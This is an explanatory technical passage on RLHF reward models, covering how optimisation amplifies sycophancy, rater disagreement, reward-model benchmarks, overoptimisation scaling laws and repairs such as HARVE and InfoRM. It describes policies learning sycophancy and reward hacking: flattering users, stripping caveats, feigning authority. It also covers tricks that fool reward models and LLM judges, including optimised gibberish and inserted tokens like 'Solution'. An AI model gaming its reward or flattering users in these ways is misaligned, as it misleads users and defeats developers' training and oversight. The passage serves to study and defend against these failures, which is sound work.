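When the KL penalty coefficient β is 1, the policy matches the raters' preferences and agrees with the user 55% of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise to (0.55/0.45)^10, or 7.4 to 1, so the policy agrees 88% of the time. So a slight bias in the preference data can become the model's normal behaviour.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters favour replies that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the team fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those differences. With the other features held equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently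 among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

The team then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the team had picked each endorsement as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

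Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, the model repeated users' mistakes less often, but some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. They also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences cannot be its only source.

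In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that light optimisation increases sycophancy if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and reduces it if they score lower. An agreeing reply can win most comparisons and still score below the average correction. For example, it might beat each of nine dull corrections 55% of the time but lose to one excellent correction 95% of the time. In Bradley–Terry scores, it leads each of the nine by 0.20 and trails the tenth by 2.94, so the corrections score 0.11 higher on average. Raters therefore need to see good corrections, not just dull ones.

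Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score replies to many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Each question had 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. This requires a reliable detector of such agreement, which the model might learn to evade during training, and they did not test the penalty in training.

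### What newer studies find

Measurements of sycophancy often fail to distinguish it from agreeing with someone who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a model first judge whether the user's claim was valid and then score how agreeable each reply was. This grader matched human labels on about 92% of a test sample. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models.

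| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of the gap came from cases where agreeing with the user was justified. This weakens the claim that models learn flattery because people reward it, but the concern remains. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Even harmless data can train a reward model to favour agreement for its own sake, if many of the users in it were right.

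The cause of these differences is uncertain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts reward agreement more because they share the misconception in the prompt. Community Alignment, with its fixed prompts and small gap, fits this conjecture, but its replies, raters and instructions also differed. Ratings from ordinary users can also cause problems, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which a later section covers.

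Replacing human raters with a model does not automatically help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 pleasant-sounding values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included the instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with rubrics that favoured each value, and again with rubrics that favoured its opposite. On average, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained to favour the values and 36.9% when trained to favour their opposites. The difference was modest, but it was still growing when training ended and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

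The same team tested 14 deployed models with 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. Sycophancy rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so training on human feedback does not inevitably produce sycophancy. Adding a short profile of the user raised the average rate by 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the users were invented and the messages were deliberately provocative, these rates do not estimate how often sycophancy occurs in everyday use.

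### When raters disagree and nobody is mistaken

A majority can also cause problems even when its members are honest and well informed. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A, perhaps because it is brisk, and 40% prefer the gentler reply B. The fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, the optimal policy depends on β as follows.

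| β | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5^10, about 58 to 1, so the minority's preferred reply almost disappears even though the reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people choose A. Developers make the problem worse if they record only the majority's choice. A then wins every recorded comparison, and the reward model's fit keeps improving as the gap between the two scores grows, so the policy moves towards always answering A even at β = 1.

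The votes also don't record how much people care. Suppose the 60% gain 1 unit of benefit from A and nothing from B, while the 40% gain 3 units from B and nothing from A. Always answering A gives an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and always answering B gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The reference model, which gives each answer half the time, averages 0.9. Training at β = 0.1 reduces this to 0.61, so even though the model learned exactly what the raters told it, it became worse for its users as a group.

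Raters' inconsistency may partly reveal how strong their preferences are. If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with these benefits as their scores, the first group would pick A 73% of the time and the second group only 5%. A would then win 46% of the votes overall, so B would have the higher fitted score. The repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that weak preferences are less stable. But a person can be perfectly consistent about something trivial, so consistency is a poor measure of benefit. Asking people how strongly they feel is more direct, though they may differ in what they mean by "slightly better" and "much better".

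### Ways to keep more than one preference

Some reward models predict a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed one such method, distributional preference learning, in 2024. A wide spread is a sign that people disagree, and the policy could then offer both versions or ask the user which they want. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that predict a mean and a standard deviation. It uses datasets with several votes on each pair of replies, so that a 60–40 split enters training as 0.6 instead of as a win for the more popular reply.

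Collecting several votes is expensive. With ten raters, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so even ten votes are often too few to show which side has the majority. A hundred raters would reduce the error to about 5 points but cost ten times as much. The distribution of votes also only describes the disagreement, so somebody still has to decide how the model should handle it.

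MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, learns a separate reward for each group of raters and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In the example, ignoring the KL penalty, the policy would answer A 75% of the time, because each group then gets an average benefit of 0.75. This is fairer than answering A 98% of the time, but the total benefit is lower than for the untrained model. The method also has to compare scores between groups. Since raters' comparisons leave the zero point of each group's reward arbitrary, the developer's choice of scale can determine which group counts as worst off.

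A personalised reward avoids the compromise. If it captured each person's preferences correctly, everyone in the example could get their favourite reply, for an average benefit of 1.8. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they had first rated replies. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama model with a variant of DPO that also learns a short numerical code for each user, and another with ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled ratings. Without knowing which was which, each participant then talked to both fine-tuned models, the original model, and a model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

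People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one was only slightly ahead of the pooled one. A typical PRISM participant had made 19 comparisons, so more data per person might widen the gap. The result suggests that pooling ratings from varied people gives most of the benefit without storing individual preferences. It does not prove that the variety caused the improvement, because the original model had no further training on such conversations.

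Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues worry about the effects over a longer period. If someone likes flattery, a reward model trained only on their ratings will learn to favour it, with no other raters to outweigh their preference.

Large datasets from several countries make all these methods more practical, but they are expensive to collect. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour and completed a training phase before they began. The dataset records who disagrees with whom, but the developer still has to decide whose preferences should take priority.

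### Where one standard is better

For some questions, the developer should not try to represent every preference. If 60% of raters believe a false claim about a drug dose, the earlier 60–40 calculation still applies, and the policy will state the wrong dose 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Giving the other 40% their own reward model would leave the majority with dangerous advice. It is better to ask pharmacists, give raters a reference to check against or, where possible, replace the vote with a verifier. Expert raters can still be misled, because training can make errors more persuasive, as a later section discusses.

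Safety needs a common standard for a similar reason. A dangerous reply can hurt the user or somebody else even if the user likes it. A common standard also seems feasible here, because the raters in *RMB* agreed much more often about harmlessness than about helpfulness.

Consistent standards can improve the reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught the models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. If one rater likes brisk replies and another dislikes them, and the data doesn't identify the raters, brevity doesn't predict which reply is preferred, so the reward model must rely on other features. A written standard for each pair avoids this, though labelling each preference with its rater might also work.

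The objection to a single standard is that it still reflects somebody's values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that much disagreement comes from ambiguity or legitimate differences in values, and cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. Moral and political questions seldom have a definitive answer, even if one side's view is called "safe".

Many prompts call for a reply that is partly the same for everyone and partly a matter of preference. A parent who asks whether to take a feverish child to hospital needs to know the same warning signs as every other parent, but may prefer a brief reply or a comforting one. A developer can have medically trained raters judge the warning signs against one written standard and ask a broader group about the tone. This requires two sets of judgements for each reply and a way to combine them into a reward.

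## Building and testing the reward model

Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons they have collected, then check whether they can trust its scores. The easiest check is to test it on more comparisons of the same kind. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy produces answers that no rater has seen, and training favours the ones the reward model scores highest.

### What goes into a reward model

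To build a reward model, the developer chooses a starting language model, a set of comparisons and the length of training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) varied all three in controlled experiments for *RewardBench 2*. The starting model often mattered most. In maths, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama and Tulu models, which fits Qwen's own strength in maths. The best set of comparisons depended on the skill. One set helped with safety and spotting off-topic answers, another with factual accuracy, and combining the two gave a better average than either alone on every starting model.

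Developers usually train a reward model on the comparisons only once, so that it doesn't memorise them. Malik and colleagues found that this caution is sometimes unnecessary. Eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained on the data twice, and the second pass did not in itself harm the policies trained with those models.

### Three levels of robustness

Tests of a reward model can measure three kinds of accuracy. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of comparisons the model ranks correctly when they come from the same source as its training data but were not used in training. *Accuracy on unfamiliar outputs* is the same share for answers unlike the training data, such as those from a newer model. *Accuracy on selected outputs* is the share for answers that were picked, or that a policy has learned to give, because the reward model scores them highly.

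A reward model can have excellent held-out accuracy and still fail on selected outputs, because selecting for high scores concentrates its rare mistakes. Suppose it ranks all answers correctly, except that one answer in 1,000 is bad but has a quirk that earns it the highest score. A random pair contains such an answer about 0.2% of the time, so held-out accuracy is at least 99.8%. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest score is kept. That answer has the quirk 1.6% of the time when n is 16, 63% when n is 1,000, and 98% when n is 4,096.

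Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the quirk raises an answer's score 1 point above the others, which all score the same, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 puts 96% of its probability on quirky answers.

Reward models can accidentally learn trivial quirks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

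### What benchmarks predict

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of prompts with answers already labelled as better or worse. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used one and gives the reward model two answers at a time. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The answers come from 20 models and some human writers, so the benchmark mostly tests accuracy on unfamiliar outputs. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original.

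The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a task on which most of the 21 top models scored below 50%. Malik and colleagues also tested general language models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest maths score, 89.8%, but came fifth overall.

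To test whether these scores predict anything useful, the team had one language model write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests. For each of 113 reward models, they kept the answers that the model scored highest. The quality of these answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in best-of-n sampling.

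Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and DPO on the same kind of data had raised that to 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to roughly the DPO result, so above a modest level a higher score made little difference. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were derived from different models, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then barely helped. The team recommends copying the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the finished model.

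Earlier studies had also found problems with using benchmark scores to predict results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive relationship between accuracy and policy performance, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Goodhart's law may explain some of this, since Malik and colleagues saw signs that outside developers had tuned their reward models to the first RewardBench.

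Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test designs that would predict better. They used maths problems, where correctness is clear, and 14 publicly available reward models. For each one they ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 answers per problem and fitted two curves, one for the reward model's own score and one for the true reward, such as the share of problems solved. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as

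γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve

A γ of zero means the two curves coincide. Across the 14 reward models, γ was closely related to how well the resulting policies performed under both best-of-n sampling and PPO. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model, so the team tried 16 tests that need less computation and checked how well each predicted γ. The table shows five of them for two policies. The r² values give the share of the variation in γ that the test score accounts for.

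| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Scoring | r², MetaMATH-Mistral | r², Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One GPT-4o solution in three styles | One GPT-4o solution in three styles | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
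| Three from random models | Three from random models | Every correct answer must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The top row shows RewardBench's maths test, which predicts almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens because people skip steps, while the rewritten versions averaged 407. A reward model can therefore tell human answers from machine answers without checking the mathematics.

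Kim and colleagues recommend building test sets from correct and wrong answers that are as similar as possible apart from correctness, with several of each per prompt, taken from many models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* similarly found that, on a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt improves a test set more than adding prompts.

The strictest scoring rule predicted γ best, but it tracked PPO results less well than best-of-n results. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark purely to predict γ. They also tested the averaged three-by-three design on code and safety with nine reward models. It ranked the models better than existing benchmarks did, though its r² on safety was not significant. The evidence is strongest for maths, and both policies were fairly small,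 with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Length and format

People often prefer longer answers, and reward models learn this from their choices, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes. This preference can be reasonable, since a longer answer may well be more thorough, but it becomes a problem when a policy adds words without adding information. The policy can also add headings, bullet points and bold type to a careless answer, because these often accompany careful ones.

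To measure length bias, developers can list the facts and advice in an answer, then write a short and a long version that each contain exactly those items. A person should check that neither version omits or adds anything. The bias is the average difference between the reward model's scores for the long and short versions. If the long versions score 0.5 points higher, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the long version over the short one by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The same method works for format if only the layout changes.

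Developers also need to test whether the score falls when they make an answer's content worse but keep its length fixed. Without this test, they could accept a useless reward model that shows no length bias only because it gives every answer the same score.

RM-Bench tests whether reward models respond to small changes in content and avoid being swayed by style, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). It presents each correct and each wrong answer in a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting, so the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in some of the nine possible comparisons. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on the hardest part of RM-Bench. Seven of the eight scored the better answer higher only 17–33% of the time on the chat prompts in that part. Guessing would give 50%, so something other than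 quality was systematically raising the scores of the worse answers.

Developers should repeat these tests on the policy's own answers throughout training. One of the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested seemed insensitive to phrasing until a policy was trained against it.

### Matched pairs of good and gamed answers

Liu and colleagues also built RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. Each pair contains a good answer and a gamed one with a single deliberate flaw. For 784 of the pairs, which concern law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add the flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The gamed answers are on average only 1% longer, so length is a poor guide to which answer is gamed. The other 419 pairs come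 from an existing general-purpose test.

The flaws include fake authority, missing steps of reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that hides an error. On the 967 pairs reserved for testing, the eight reward models scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. Some results for individual flaws were much worse. GRM-Llama-3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 100% on one kind of broken reasoning but only 21% on "hedge stripping", where the gamed answer leaves out a necessary caveat. It would usually score a confident "this applies" above a lawyer's "this probably applies, but check the deadline in your state".

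Larger reward models did not reliably score higher. One with 20 billion parameters averaged 79.9%, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%. Developers should look at the score for each pattern, because a policy can exploit a single weakness.

Matched pairs make it clear what went wrong, but they cover only flaws that somebody thought of. People and GPT-5-mini wrote the gamed answers without searching for the ones that would score highest, so the pairs test accuracy on unfamiliar outputs rather than on outputs optimised for reward.

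### Searching for answers that score too highly

An adversarial search optimises against the reward model to find bad answers that score highly. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tried this on the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to produce high-scoring text, with a set-up that turned its output into nonsense. The attack used only the reward model's scores, not its inner workings.

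In the more successful of two versions, the gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. All 800 gibberish responses beat the corresponding GPT-5 answer. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.4, and none beat the GPT-5 answer. The reward model therefore handled unfamiliar nonsense correctly and failed only on nonsense that the search had selected, so a test with random strings would not have revealed the failure.

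Zhang and colleagues ran the search with no KL penalty, which would strongly discourage such gibberish in ordinary RLHF. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used for most of their PPO runs, a lead of 26.3 points can offset a reference probability lower by a factor of exp(526). If each token of nonsense is 10,000 times less likely than a token of ordinary text, about 57 tokens cancel the lead, and the attacker could write up to 2,048. Fluent answers with undeserved scores are a greater practical danger, because the reference model already gives them a reasonable probability.

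Language models acting as judges can be even easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding the word "Solution", or a single colon, could earn a high grade regardless of the answer. In other studies, swapping the order of two candidates or adding phrases that suggested a social consensus raised the grade. Developers can catch some of these problems with little effort by grading nearly empty replies and judging every pair in both orders.

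For a more realistic search, developers can draw many answers to each prompt from the policy, keep those the reward model scores highest and ask people to compare them with answers picked at random. If people don't prefer the high-scoring answers, further optimisation against that reward model is unlikely to help.

### When an accurate reward model teaches badly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how far apart a reward model places the answers that a particular policy is likely to give. They measure this with the reward variance, which for two answers A and B drawn at random from the policy is

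reward variance = ½ × average of (r(A) − r(B))²

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with X or Y, each half the time, and X is better. One reward model ranks every possible answer correctly but scores X at 0.51 and Y at 0.49. Another scores them 0.9 and 0.1 but gets many other answers wrong, none of which this policy ever gives. The reward variance is 0.0001 for the accurate model and 0.16 for the other. If one adjustable number sets the log-odds of X over Y, the slope of the average reward is

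p(X) × p(Y) × (r(X) − r(Y))

This is 0.005 for the accurate reward model and 0.2 for the less accurate one, so the policy initially moves towards X 40 times faster with the less accurate model.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average proxy or true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The second result assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a high-variance proxy produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

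Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 10 multiplies their variance by 100 without distinguishing the answers any better, so developers should put reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would remove the difference between the two reward models in the example, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO in practice.

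Since reward variance depends on the policy's answers, a reward model can work well for training one policy and badly for another. This might partly explain why a change of model family hurt PPO in Malik and colleagues' experiments. A developer can check the variance before training by sampling several answers to each training prompt and scoring them with the reward model.

A wider spread of reward scores can also do harm. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that a reward model may score equally good answers differently because of irrelevant features, and that a policy can learn to exploit those differences. The paper calls this oversensitivity and proposes rounding the scores to a few levels. If good answers score between 0.7 and 0.9 and bad ones between 0.1 and 0.3, a threshold at 0.5 gives every good answer a 1 and every bad answer a 0. The policy then gains nothing by moving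 from one good answer to another. If the two ranges overlap, the threshold will misclassify some answers.

One part of RewardBench 2 tests this with questions that have many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

### Repairing the weaknesses

When a test reveals a weakness in the reward model, the obvious repair is to add counterfactual data, which consists of pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. If one answer has a flaw in its content, the other is labelled the winner. If the answers differ only in length, they are labelled a tie, and training on the pair moves their scores closer together.

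Liu and colleagues tested the first kind of pair. For each reward model, they picked the three or four patterns in the legal part of RewardHackBench on which it did worst, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of general comparisons and pairs from the benchmark's training set. With five general comparisons for every benchmark pair, the average score on the weak patterns rose from 62.3% to 69.6%, and the gains ranged from about 2 to 17 points. The training set had fewer than 200 pairs, so a larger one might have helped more, but someone would have to write new pairs for every new weakness.

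InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not need a list of weaknesses. It trains the reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses the prompt and answer into an internal code and computes the score from that code. In outline, training maximises

information about the raters' choice − λ × information about the text

The weight λ penalises keeping details of the text that do not help to predict which answer raters chose. This should remove accidental associations, such as a phrase that appeared in a few winning answers. It is less likely to remove length bias, because length does help to predict raters' choices, so the code will probably retain it. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also warn that such constraints often make RLHF less effective by restricting what the policy can learn.

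Liu and colleagues' method, HARVE, edits a finished reward model without retraining it. The model's last layer computes the score by multiplying each internal feature of the answer by a weight and adding the results. From pairs of good and gamed answers, HARVE selects those where the model scores the gamed answer higher and averages the difference between their features. It then removes the part of the weights that rewards this difference.

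Suppose there are only two features, correctness with weight 2 and confident tone with weight 1. A good answer with values (1, 0) scores 2, and a gamed answer with values (0.7, 1) scores 2.4. If HARVE identifies confident tone as the problem and sets its weight to 0, the good answer still scores 2 but the gamed answer drops to 1.4. A stronger edit makes the weight negative, so that a confident tone lowers the score. Liu and colleagues used stronger edits of this kind for all eight reward models.

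HARVE raised the average on the weak patterns from 62.3% to 86.2%, a gain of 24 points, although the paper's summary gives 21.1. On the remaining patterns, five reward models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points. Scores on the hard part of RM-Bench rose for seven of the eight models, but the team had chosen the edit's strength partly from those scores. Removing only a general direction for length and polish did not help on average, so the weaknesses involved more than style. HARVE needs access to the reward model's internals and examples of each flaw. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with an edited reward model, so it is unknown whether the policy would learn to exploit another weakness.

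A repair can also leave the reward model alone and change how much training relies on each score. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on the sign of the advantage, which determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely. They use GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For each answer, they calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the sign:

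Δ = |advantage| / distance of the answer's features from the group average

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error they want to guard against. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, with feature distances of 1 and 5, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the more typical answer less than it otherwise would and makes the unusual one less likely.

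Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and general instructions, using a separate reward model as the gold reward. In most settings, the method had a higher win rate than the alternatives, including an ensemble of reward models. It requires only one reward model and none of its training data, so developers can use it with a downloaded model. But it accounts only for errors in the last layer. If the reward model scores a gamed answer far above the others in its group and the answer's features are close to the group average, Δ is large and training will still reinforce the answer.

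## Deciding how far to optimise

No repair removes every error from a reward model, so developers also have to decide how hard to train against it.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the point at which further optimisation stops helping. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so they replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

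They optimised in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average reward is zero, these curves fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

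Here α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is not the KL coefficient, which has the same symbol. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means the reward model's errors cancel the gain sooner.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and probably fails near the start of training.

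For best-of-n sampling, nobody has to measure the KL divergence, because it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's answers. It wins if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so selection makes it n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the winning answers gives the formula.

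With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward changes as follows.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, where it equals α²/4β = 1.25. Sixteen samples already give 79% of this maximum for about 1% of the computing needed to reach it. Nobody will draw 200 billion samples per prompt, so in this example best-of-n sampling wastes a lot of computing long before it does serious harm. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling can.

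The formulas also show that stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. Halfway to the peak, measured in d, best-of-n sampling has reached 75% of its maximum gain and reinforcement learning 85%. At twice the distance of the peak, best-of-n has lost all of its gain and reinforcement learning 39%. These percentages are the same for any α and β, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is should aim below their best guess.

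The curves average results over many prompts, and individual prompts are erratic. Gao and colleagues asked their policy, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although its proxy score was almost four times that of the sponge answer. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had the highest gold score of all, 0.55. A developer who reads only a few transcripts could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

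A more basic limitation is that the experiment measures only how far the proxies depart from the gold model, because the gold model supplied all the labels. If human raters prefer flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will give it higher scores, and extra flattery will appear as progress on the fitted curve. The real peak may therefore come earlier than this kind of experiment suggests.

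### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were more robust. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, while β shrank steadily as the reward model grew. The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move it far. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their sizes. This seems to conflict with the poor record of accuracy tests in the previous section, but these reward models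 shared an architecture and a source of labels, unlike the public ones in those tests.

Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not overoptimise sooner, though it gained less from optimisation. If this holds more widely, developers could look for the stopping point with a small policy before training a large one, but two sizes are very weak evidence.

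The stopping point for one optimisation method does not carry over to another. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert says that reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n sampling. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. The two methods look more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning eventually peaked at a higher gold reward.

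Later experiments support the general shape of the curve more firmly than the exact formulas. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

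√(the smaller of log M and K)

If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy that stays within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2K). At 2 nats, for example, the limit is two standard deviations. The comparisons set a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about the rest. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Allowing more KL than the data supports therefore risks overoptimisation for no gain, and allowing less leaves some of the data unused.

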